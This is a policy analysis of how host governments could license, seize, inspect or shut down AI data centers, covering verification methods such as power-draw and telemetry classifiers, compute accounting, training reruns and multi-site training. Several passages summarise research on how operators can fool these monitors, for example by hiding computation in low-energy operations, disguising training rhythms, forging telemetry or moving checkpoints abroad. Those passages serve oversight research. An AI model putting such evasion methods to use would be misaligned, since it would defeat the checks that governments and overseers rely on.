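Singapore's parliament passed a law in October 2026 that will require about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers to hold a licence. Lee (2026) reported in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* that the regulator can fine operators up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore, and may act against those that miss their economic promises. Since economic promises have little to do with security, this condition suggests that a legislature could use data center licences for other purposes too, including AI safety.

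### Cutting off the power

Two governments have shut down large cryptocurrency mines, which are simple data centers full of specialized chips, by cutting off their electricity. In June 2021, authorities in the Chinese province of Sichuan told power companies to stop supplying 26 suspected mines within days. Many owners shipped their machines to Kazakhstan, where the grid operator cut off miners during a power shortage in January 2022.

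Neither government needed to enter a building or understand what was on the machines, which makes disconnection attractive to a host with few technical experts. If a site had its own generators, the host would also have to cut off their fuel or order the operator to shut down.

### Taking control

A government can also decide who runs a site without seizing it. Chinese law bars foreign companies from owning or operating certain cloud infrastructure, so in 2017 Amazon sold the hardware of its Beijing cloud region to a local partner, Sinnet, for up to 2 billion yuan. Amazon kept its intellectual property and continued to supply the technology.

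The Netherlands acted more suddenly in 2025 against Nexperia, a Nijmegen chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers need in large numbers. Its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, planned to ship machines out of its German and British sites and transfer patents to China, according to people cited in Bloomberg Government's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025).

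On September 30 the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a Dutch and European business, while normal production continued, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Separately, some of Nexperia's executives went to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, whose Enterprise Chamber handles disputes inside companies. The chamber suspended Zhang and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under a temporary administrator. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) denies that the government had any part in that decision.

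Wingtech's subsidiary still owns its Nexperia shares, although press reports often called the Nexperia case a seizure. The subsidiary lost its majority of votes for the duration of the case, according to De Rechtspraak's *Ruling Nexperia Enterprise Chamber*.

China retaliated within days by barring Nexperia's Chinese sites from exporting. Those sites packaged about 70% of the chips the company made in Europe, and carmakers soon ran short. The Dutch minister suspended the order on November 19, 50 days after issuing it. The government had received assurances that China would lift the restrictions, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold*. Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) points out that the minister did not revoke the order, so it could take effect again.

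The court's measures lasted longer than the minister's. The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia* reported that the court ordered an investigation into Nexperia in February 2026, and Zhang stayed out. The Dutch state kept much of what it wanted after the minister backed down, because the court had reached a similar result on different grounds.

The dispute was expensive for both companies. Wingtech lost 8.7 billion yuan in 2025, partly because it no longer controlled Nexperia (The Next Web, *Wingtech sues Nexperia in Chinese court over Dutch government's semiconductor seizure*). Chinese courts cannot give orders to the Dutch government, but they can act against Nexperia's factories in China. In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech and others for $2 billion in damages (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026). The Enterprise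 Chamber told Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

A host government that took control of a data center would start from a better position than the Dutch government did. The whole site would be in its territory, so no other government could stop half of the production line. But it would still depend on foreign suppliers for replacement chips and software, and foreign governments would probably retaliate through those suppliers.

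### Expropriation and the limits on a host

Expropriation goes further, since the state becomes the owner. The best-known cases concern oil, mines and farmland. Investment treaties usually allow a state to expropriate foreign property for a public purpose if it pays compensation and does not discriminate. A company that goes unpaid can take the state to arbitration.

Arbitration under an investment treaty protects the investor's money much better than it protects a training run. Venezuela took over ConocoPhillips's oil projects in 2007, and arbitrators awarded the company about $8.7 billion in 2019. AI chips would be obsolete long before a case of that length ended. Even Wingtech, which kept its shares, could not begin arbitration right away. It notified the Dutch government of a claim under the China-Netherlands investment treaty on October 15, 2025, and the treaty gave the two sides six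 months to settle first. A Dutch company can challenge such an order in court, but the order stays in force during the review, according to Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025).

The United States has no bilateral investment treaty with Britain, India, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, so an American company that wants treaty protection in one of them may need to invest through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the host.

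Contracts give data center companies limited protection against regulatory changes. A&O Shearman describes how operators and tenants negotiate over who pays when regulations change. These clauses move the loss from one company to another but do not bind the government. A few host governments sign investment agreements in which they promise compensation if they change the rules.

A host that wants more data centers has a stronger reason not to seize one without compensation. An investor who expects a 2% chance each year of such a loss will value a site's future earnings roughly as if the cost of capital had risen from 6% to 8%. Every later project in the country would face that higher cost of capital. The United States could also refuse to license more chips for the host, and the seized site would then become outdated within a few years.

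A government that seized a data center would also have to keep it running. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. The operator often also owns the software that spreads the work across the chips. Without the operator's staff, the government might not be able to make good use of chips worth billions of dollars.

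### Why a seized building may not yield a usable model

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a single disk. If the developer has encrypted the disk, the host government can't use its contents without the key, which may be in another country.

The developer can also destroy the files by deleting the only key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once. The British bill would let inspectors order an operator to preserve material unaltered, but the developer's engineers may be the ones with the key, and they may be abroad.

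The best time for a host government to take a model's weights is while the chips are using them, because chips must decrypt the weights to compute with them. Someone who controls a running machine may be able to copy the weights from its memory, though some newer chips make this harder by encrypting data whenever it leaves the processor. Cutting the power first would erase the memory. To get a usable model, the host would therefore need surprise and skilled staff, or the cooperation of someone who works at the data center.

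Without the weights, a government could still run any model that its developer had published for download, or try to train its own. It would have full legal title to the chips in either case.

### Data embassies

A host government can also give up some of its powers by agreeing to treat a data center, or part of one, as subject to another state's law. This arrangement is called a data embassy. Estonia set the precedent in 2017, when it signed a treaty with Luxembourg to keep copies of its most important government databases in a data center there, because it worried that an attack could destroy the originals. International law protects diplomatic missions from searches, but a server room does not clearly count as one, so the two governments wrote similar protections into the treaty. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian premises without Estonia's consent.

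Estonia's premises hold a state's own records. Saudi Arabia's communications regulator proposed to apply the idea to commercial computing in its draft Global AI Hub Law, which it published for consultation in April 2025. The draft describes three arrangements:

- **Private hub.** A foreign government has a data center for its exclusive use, under its own law, with privileges that it agrees with Saudi Arabia.
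- **Extended hub.** A company runs the data center, and a foreign government's law applies there by agreement between the two governments.
- **Virtual hub.** A provider in Saudi Arabia serves customers whose data comes under the law of a designated foreign state. That state's courts can issue orders about the data.

A&O Shearman lists Saudi Arabia alongside Luxembourg among the states that have set themselves up as hosts for data embassies.

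Who could inspect a training run in such a zone depends on the type of hub. In a private hub, the foreign government could send its own inspectors, and Saudi officials would generally need its permission to enter. In an extended hub, foreign officials could also inspect a private developer's run if the agreement between the governments allowed them to visit. They would then have the host's permission, which they normally lack abroad.

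A virtual hub would split oversight between Saudi Arabia and the foreign state. A foreign court could order the provider to produce a customer's files, but the order would not entitle foreign inspectors to enter the data center. Saudi inspectors could enter it but might have no right to read the files. If the foreign state had no law on training runs, its courts would have nothing to enforce, and a run in the hub could receive less oversight than one at an ordinary Saudi site.

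The host government could still put pressure on a data embassy without entering it, because the host controls the territory that the site's power lines and fiber cables cross.

### Danger or public authority

Brookings treats most host powers as a risk to the United States. If American companies came to depend on data centers abroad, host governments could use that dependence as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, and moving the data centers would be slow and expensive. The paper compares this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, but doubts that data centers will become as concentrated.

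There is still little evidence that host governments will use data centers as leverage. The Brookings paper, which Google's philanthropic arm helped fund, is meant to set out questions for later research, and it gives no example of a host doing this. Its main incident is an attack from outside the host country, in which Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East in March 2026. Nexperia is a better example of leverage, although in that case China used its control of factories that another company needed.

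In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei worries that an undemocratic government could expropriate a large data center and use the AI models running there for its own ends. He considers this less serious than the threat from China, which develops frontier models itself, because seizing a data center does not give a country the ability to advance the frontier. He sees some benefits in building data centers abroad, especially if companies from democracies control them, and thinks these sites pose little risk unless they are very large. He still recommends caution in countries with weak legal safeguards.

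His scenario requires the host to obtain working weights as well as chips. A developer could reduce the danger by keeping its best models off such sites or storing the keys elsewhere. Neither measure would help if the government could force or persuade insiders to cooperate.

Advocates of digital sovereignty see the same powers as ordinary public authority and foreign control as the danger. British MPs proposed in June 2026 that the government assess the risks of relying on overseas technology in critical infrastructure, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs call for UK government to back sovereign IT* (2026). The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would introduce sovereignty assessments for the cloud services that public bodies use. On this view, a foreign company that builds a data center should accept local inspectors just as a foreign chemical company does, because local residents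 live with the consequences and can vote out the government.

That argument is strongest for inspections and security orders that a court can review. It supports expropriation only where the host pays and has a genuine public purpose. It has had little to do with AI safety so far, because sovereignty advocates mostly want reliable services and protection for their citizens' data. Brookings judges host powers by American interests. By that standard, a British order that delayed an American training run would be a harm, even if British inspectors had found a danger that no American law required the developer to report.

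## What an inspection at the site would reveal

Suppose the host's inspectors can go anywhere in the 200 MW site discussed earlier, with its roughly 140,000 H100 chips, and can attach instruments and ask for records. They could soon establish how much computing the site is capable of, but it would be much harder to find out how much it has actually done and whether any of that was training.

### Images, chip counts and cameras

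Inspectors can use satellite and thermal images without anyone's consent. Epoch AI already uses satellite images to estimate a site's power, and thermal images show whether the site is giving off heat, but neither shows whether it is training a model. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), intelligence agencies could probably find sites as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but it is unclear whether they could find sites of 1,000.

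Inside a data center, inspectors can count the chips and compare serial numbers with sales records, which would expose missing or smuggled chips. This needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) states that such visits could begin immediately, with security cameras to make sure that no chips leave between visits.

The number of chips limits how much computation the site can perform. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, 140,000 H100s can perform about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days. Inspectors should also trace the cables, since chips connected only by slow links are poorly suited to a large run. Cameras can record later rewiring, but neither cameras nor a visual inspection can show what software the chips are running.

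### Total electricity use

A power meter is a poor way to count operations when the operator is cheating, according to tests on Nvidia A100 chips by Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. Every operation takes energy, but the energy per 16-bit operation varied by a factor of two, partly because some numbers take less energy to multiply than others. An operator can declare a job, run it on numbers that need little energy, and use the energy saved for other work. When the researchers tried this, they hid work equal to 41% of the chip's full capacity, and the total energy still looked consistent with the declared job.

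In the worst case calculated, the hidden work could exceed the most the chip could do at the declared precision. However, the measured operations that used the least energy were multiplications by zero, which compute nothing useful. Running part of a real AI model took about five times as much energy per operation, so an operator could probably hide less useful work than these figures suggest. Rerunning the declared job would narrow the range further, but only if inspectors also knew the chips' clock speed, which they can't yet observe reliably.

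### Telling training from serving users

An inspector can learn more from how electricity use changes over time than from the total. In most large training runs, power falls by around 30% about once a second, each time the chips pause to combine their updates to the model. Serving users doesn't produce this regular pattern because their requests arrive at irregular times.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) present software for finding this rhythm even when its speed drifts. They tested it on simulated power data from a facility that was either training a large model or serving users, with a few small training jobs in the background in both cases. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of the training runs and raised false alarms 1% of the time. The method requires a meter that takes at least two readings a second. A utility's billing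 meter, which typically adds up use over 15 minutes or more, is far too slow, but inspectors could clamp a faster one onto the supply cable.

The researchers also simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only making large changes to the amount of work per cycle was very effective. The best version hid training in 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the software detected 87% of the runs disguised this way. In a small experiment, this disguise also required 93% more computing for the same result.

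These results still need testing at a real facility. A large battery between the chips and the meter could flatten the signal completely. Operators may install one anyway, because swings in demand cause trouble for the grid. Inspectors with access to the site could put a second meter between the battery and the chips.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the software updated the model's weights.

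They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The hardest disguise to detect was to train only a small add-on to the model and mix this with a lot of ordinary inference. The classifier detected it 48% to 88% of the time, or at least 98% of the time with an extra rule for spotting the dip.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that identifies training from the readings chips report about themselves, such as temperature, power and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, with up to eight chips working together, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% when someone who knew how the classifier worked disguised the training in ways unfamiliar to the classifier. Training spread over several chips was easier to detect,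 at 99.6% or better, partly because of the traffic between them. However, the operator's own software supplies these readings and could forge them.

A third approach is to learn what the permitted work looks like and flag everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this with 23.4 hours of supply-current recordings from one H200 running a small model. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But inspectors have to record the permitted work on the operator's chips, and the operator can contaminate those recordings with training. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training, and nothing showed that it was failing.

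Even a small error rate would produce many false alarms at a large site. If each chip triggered one every 8.8 hours, 140,000 chips would trigger about 16,000 an hour. Inspectors would therefore have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips that appear to be training together for days.

They could also examine the network. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the number of chips, steady near-peak activity and particular communication patterns as signs of frontier training, and suggests measuring them at the chips or at network switches. None of the experiments above measured how accurately switch traffic alone would indicate training.

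### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at each task. This is the same kind of computation as answering a user, and it can take up most of the computing in a training run. Developers often run this work on separate chips, which regularly receive new weights from the chips that update the model. A probe on one of the generating chips would detect ordinary inference.

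None of the experiments above lists reinforcement learning as a workload, so nobody knows how well these methods would detect it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they grow more alike.

To tell whether chips are serving users or generating text for reinforcement learning, inspectors would have to look at the whole site. Answers to users leave the building, while most text from reinforcement learning stays inside. An operator could fake outgoing traffic, but would find it harder to hide new weights repeatedly arriving at the chips that generate text, because weights contain much more data than text does.

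This difference could also help inspectors prevent training. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text but not the adjustments that chips exchange in training. If each chip produces 1,000 tokens (fragments of text) a second, at 4 bytes each, the group's output needs about 4 megabits per second. Even on a link ten times as fast, a new copy of a model with a trillion 16-bit weights would take more than four days to arrive, which would make reinforcement learning very slow. Developers might get around this by sending only compressed changes to the weights. The slow links would also hamper legitimate services that handle video.

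### Checking the operator's account

Operators usually keep logs of which customer used which chips and when. In compute accounting, the operator explains what every chip did, and inspectors check whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a hidden run.

Even a small gap in the logs can matter. In 30 days, 140,000 chips provide about 100 million chip-hours. If the logs leave 5% of that time unexplained, the missing chip-hours are enough for a training run of 7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 7% of a 10^26 FLOP run, but seven times the threshold above which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want to ban training.

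An operator can falsify its logs, or may not know what a tenant is running. Inspectors could check the declared work by rerunning samples of it. The developer would hand over its code, its data and two successive checkpoints, and the inspectors would repeat the training from the first checkpoint to see whether it produced the second.

Inspectors would need to rerun only a small part of the training run. If 5% of the declared segments are false, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one false segment (1 − 0.95^60). For a run of 10^26 FLOP divided into 10,000 segments, rerunning 60 would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about two and a half weeks on 1,000 H100s.

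An operator could still cheat an inspection that reruns part of the training. Chips may add numbers in a different order each time, so reruns rarely match the original exactly and inspectors have to tolerate small differences. Researchers have yet to develop good tests for code and data designed to pass a partial rerun. A successful rerun also shows only that the declared work is genuine, and the operator may have done other work as well.

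The developer would give the inspectors some of its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart therefore want training reruns done in a data center that all parties trust, which they call "a tall order".

### Three proposals for verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) combines many of these methods into six layers. It focuses on projects that use thousands of chips for months. According to the paper, each layer could eventually be enough on its own to verify compliance. The table shows what a host would have to allow for each layer.

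| Layer | What the host would have to allow | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Confidential analysis of records the chips keep, and perhaps replacement of insecure chips | Thoroughly vetted designs, and their adoption in leading chips |
| Network taps | Devices that intercept data between chips | Suitable taps, and software to compare traffic with declared work |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and other sensors, plus reruns | Tamper-proof enclosures, better models of expected power use, trusted computers for reruns |
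| Whistleblower programs | Confidential reports from staff to inspectors | No new technology, but effectiveness is uncertain |
| Interviews | Questioning of staff | No new technology, but effectiveness is uncertain |
| National intelligence | Nothing, since other states can act without consent | Other countries may not trust the findings |

The first three layers require the operator to let people modify its equipment and the developer to supply code and data, in addition to the host's permission. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but they expect that operators could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. The layers that rely on people could be put in place sooner.

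Scher and Thiergart are more willing to make up for missing technology with physical access. Under their approach, a host would have to admit foreign inspectors to count chips, install cameras and perhaps restrict network links. Some methods would also need temporary access to code. They thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test, in less than two years, one kind of secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its activity. But they thought most of the methods they surveyed were years from ready. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that tamper-resistant ways to read a chip's own counters still did not exist.

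The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, published in November 2025, is the most demanding of the three. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitors those above 10^22. The main duties for a host are:

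- **Registration (Article V).** It must place every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility, list the chips by type, location and, where available, serial number, and update the list at least every 90 days. Moving chips takes 14 days' notice and approval.
- **Approval of runs (Article IV).** It must report each monitored run in advance, including all code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing before it starts.
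- **Continuous verification (Article VII).** It must accept methods such as resident inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns. If these cannot provide enough assurance, the chips must be switched off.
- **Checks on research (Article IX).** Interviews and auditors inside high-risk organizations would help enforce a ban on certain research.

At these thresholds, occasional visits would be useless. The 200 MW site could perform 10^22 FLOP in three minutes and 10^24 in five hours.

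The draft also gives most hosts little power. A country such as Norway would have to report the run and open the site, but the American and Chinese inspectors would decide whether the run went ahead. The draft leaves many details to annexes that nobody has written. The proposal cites an estimate that chip features secure enough for remote monitoring would take two to five years to develop, and it acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

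### How nuclear safeguards compare

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds the comparison with AI appealing because frontier training, like nuclear work, needs large, visible facilities and scarce equipment that inspectors can count. The AI supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many of its steps have only one to three companies, while each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

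Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agency sends its own inspectors, though a state can object to particular inspectors. Operators report how much nuclear material they started with, received, shipped and have left, and inspectors take measurements to check these reports. The agency pays particular attention to any amount that might be enough for a bomb, which it puts at 8 kg for plutonium. It also has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to figures quoted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues.

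Compute accounting resembles nuclear material accounting, but it tracks chip-hours instead of kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors can still detect missing plutonium at the next inspection, but a secret training run leaves no physical shortfall. If they arrived a week after the run, they would find the right number of chips with the right serial numbers, and the finished model might already be abroad. The amount of computing that matters also falls over time because better algorithms keep reducing what a given capability requires, while a bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did decades ago.

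The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections only voluntarily. An AI agreement that similarly exempted the United States and China from mandatory inspections would leave out more than 80% of the world's AI computing capacity.

The IAEA also inspects a country to reassure other countries. A host government that inspects a foreign company's data center wants reassurance for itself, so a domestic regulator is a closer comparison. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. But unlike the owner of a reactor, an AI developer can avoid inspectors by continuing the training run from a checkpoint in another country.

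### Judging whether the model is dangerous

Even with perfect accounting, the host would learn only how much computing a run used and what kind of work it was. The host would still not know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or would deceive its users. Baker and colleagues likewise distinguish whether a developer followed a technical rule, which inspectors can verify, from whether the rule reduces the risk.

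To find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities, evaluators need to test the model itself. They might give it tasks in biology or hacking, let it use software tools, and ask for a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Belfield thinks independent testers will need controlled access to the model and perhaps to its weights. They also need to be sure they are testing the model the developer trained or plans to release. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of evaluation is at an early stage, so even a test of the right model may miss important properties.

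Evaluators would also want to see the developer's own test results and ask its staff about odd behavior during training. If an American company trained a model in Norway, those staff might all be in California, where Norwegian inspectors have no right of entry. Evaluators could run their own tests over a network, but they would need the developer's cooperation.

The results of a test at the end of training can also go out of date. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that models increasingly gain abilities after training, when developers let them reason for longer or connect them to tools. Existing compute thresholds do not cover these gains. Ansari examined twenty ways of overseeing models in use and rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The country hosting the training run may also have no authority over the data centers where the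 model later operates.

A host would need several kinds of expertise. Electrical and network engineers could install the instruments and interpret the readings. Reruns would require people who have trained large models, and most of them work for the companies under inspection. Evaluations would require specialists in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, as well as people skilled at drawing out a model's capabilities.

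Some governments have built part of this expertise in AI safety institutes. In 2024 Belfield listed the members of an international network of such institutes, including Britain, the United States, Singapore, Japan and France. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which host or are building very large sites, were not on the list. They could ask a foreign institute to evaluate a model, but they would then depend on another government's experts.

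## What a shutdown order would achieve

A host government without the experts to judge a model can still order its training to stop. Suppose an American company operates the 200 MW site in Norway and rents it to a French developer, and the Norwegian government orders a halt three days into a nine-week run. The government would need a legal basis for the order, and would have to decide whom to send it to and what exactly has to stop.

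### Carrying out the order

The obvious recipient of a shutdown order is the data center's operator, which has staff at the site and controls the power. But the developer's engineers run the training software, so the operator would probably pass the order on to them with a deadline. The engineers would save a final checkpoint and end the job, and the operator would then switch off the servers. If the developer refused, the operator could switch off the servers anyway. If the operator refused too, the government would have to cut off the grid supply and stop any generators.

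The government could also order the operator to stop training but let it keep using the chips to serve customers. This would cost the operator much less than a full shutdown and be easier to defend in court as proportionate. But inspectors would have to keep checking that training had not resumed, whereas a power meter is enough to show that a site is off.

Norway could also forbid the developer to resume the run abroad, but it would have trouble enforcing the ban against a company whose staff and storage are in France.

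### What the developer loses

Stopping a run destroys very little work, because developers expect failures and save their progress regularly. In a cluster of about 100,000 chips, something fails roughly every 18 minutes, and a conventional recovery stalls the whole job for about ten minutes, according to figures quoted in *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on faster recovery. Developers of such runs commonly save a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes.

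Saving too often slows a run down, while saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the trillion-parameter Chinese model Ling-1T, turns this trade-off into a formula. If each save costs C minutes and the run fails F times a day, saving every s minutes costs

1440C/s + Fs/2 minutes a day.

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work lost to failures, which averages half an interval per failure. The total is lowest when s = √(2880C/F). Ling-1T's developers saved every 48 minutes, which would be ideal if, for example, each save took 48 seconds and the run failed once a day.

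At that interval, an order that took effect without warning would destroy an average of 24 minutes of work. Larger clusters fail more often, so their developers have reason to save more often and would lose even less time in a sudden stop. *Checkmate* (2025) estimates that a failure in Meta's Llama 3 run wasted an average of 4,096 chip-hours if checkpoints were 30 minutes apart. All 419 failures wasted up to $15 million, or about $36,000 each.

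A planned stop loses even less time. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examined 23 interrupted runs on a cluster of 504 chips. The average loss was 0.98 hours, but when operators stopped a run shortly after a checkpoint, they lost only three to six minutes.

Some newer systems, including PHOENIX, save the state of the training run in the machines' memory after every step. These copies protect against the failure of a few machines, but they would disappear if the whole site lost power. To resume the run after a sudden outage, the developer would need a copy on disk.

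### Moving the run elsewhere

To resume at another site, the developer first has to get the checkpoint there. Take a model with 2 trillion weights. A checkpoint needs about 16 bytes for each, because the training software stores running averages that help it decide how to change the weight next, as well as the weight itself. That makes 32 TB. Over a 100 Gbit/s link, sending it takes

(32 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10^11 bits per second = 2,560 seconds,

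or about 45 minutes with a little allowance for delays. A Norwegian order that gave a day's notice would leave plenty of time for this. If Norway cut off the power and the network at once, the developer would have to fall back on its latest backup elsewhere. A daily backup of 32 TB takes only about 3 Gbit/s on average, so a developer that made one would lose a day's work at most.

Restarting the training run takes longer than loading the checkpoint. The chips first have to set up communication with each other, which can take 1,000 seconds with 2,048 chips, according to *FFTrainer* (2025). Each machine then loads its part of the checkpoint in tens of seconds. If the new site has a different make of chip, engineers may also have to adapt the software, which could take weeks.

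The hardest part of resuming a halted training run elsewhere would be finding the chips. Supply was tight in the spring of 2026, and the hourly price of an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year, Epoch AI reported. But the biggest developers can take chips from their other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so replacing the 140,000 at the Norwegian site would have taken about 8% of them. OpenAI could have freed that many by postponing experiments or serving fewer users. A small developer would have to rent chips at short notice or give up. The order would therefore do the most damage to small developers, which are the least likely to be training a frontier model.

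### Training one model at several sites

A developer may also have spread the run over several sites from the start. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* reported that Microsoft has built data centers for this purpose in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025. Dedicated fiber-optic cables connect the two, and Microsoft plans to add other American sites, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. The company says it split the work because no single location offers enough land and power.

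Google also trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centers earlier, according to its technical report, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* notes that Google has not made clear how many sites it used or how far apart they were. Slides from the machine learning conference ICML also list Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as multi-site runs.

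The difficulty is the amount of data that has to pass between sites, since chips normally pool their adjustments after every step. For the 2-trillion-weight model, at 2 bytes per adjustment, each site has to send 4 TB per step. If a step takes 20 seconds, the link must carry at least 1.6 Tbit/s, and considerably more to keep the chips from spending most of their time waiting. Distance matters less. A signal takes about 11 milliseconds to travel from Wisconsin to Atlanta and back, which is negligible if the sites exchange data once per step. That delay would be too long for the exchanges that chips make many times within a step, so developers keep those inside one site.

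*GeoPipe* (2025) notes that long links also lose more data and often share their capacity with other traffic. Microsoft avoids both problems by paying for its own cables. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Transformer that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers.

The alternative is to communicate less. In a method called DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, H, before comparing results. The software then calculates how far each copy has moved from the common starting point and averages the differences:

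Δ = average over all sites of (old weights − site's new weights).

It uses Δ to update the common model, sends the new weights to every site, and repeats the process. This cuts the total traffic by a factor of H. A later version sends the model in pieces at different times to avoid overloading the link. Splitting the 2-trillion-weight model into 24 pieces and sending one at each step reduces the required bandwidth from 1.6 Tbit/s to about 67 Gbit/s.

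The newest version of DiLoCo also keeps training when a site drops out. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a central program called the syncer collects updates from whichever sites are ready, without waiting for the rest. A site that returns after an interruption copies the current state from another site and rejoins. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent hardware failures, a system split into eight groups did 88% of the useful work it could have done without failures, compared with 58% for a conventional system that drops failed chips and continues. The finished models performed about equally well.

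According to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google used the paper's method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions connected by links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional methods over the same links.

These models are far smaller than frontier models. Among the runs for which the Decoupled DiLoCo paper gives both model size and amount of training data, the largest trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of 10^26. The results held up as the models grew to 9 billion parameters, but nobody has published a test near frontier scale.

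Results outside Google are weaker. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) trained a small model across three supercomputers. The model's final perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for the same training at one site. But the run lost no training data, even though sites left it four times.

For the next few years, developers will probably keep most frontier runs at one site or a few well-connected ones. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10 GW run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, runs by volunteers who pool chips over the internet are growing about twentyfold a year but are unlikely to gather enough computing for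 a frontier model this decade.

### How multi-site training divides authority

If a run used sites in five countries, each government could inspect and stop only the part on its own territory. A law that applied above a certain number of FLOP might not cover the run if it counted only the computing done within the country. Inspectors in one country could discover that a site was exchanging weights with others, but would need help from the other countries to learn the run's total size.

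A developer could replace the syncer much more easily than a building full of AI chips, because the syncer runs on ordinary processors and needs far less computing than the sites doing the training. The country hosting it therefore doesn't necessarily have more power than the countries hosting those sites, even though every update passes through it.

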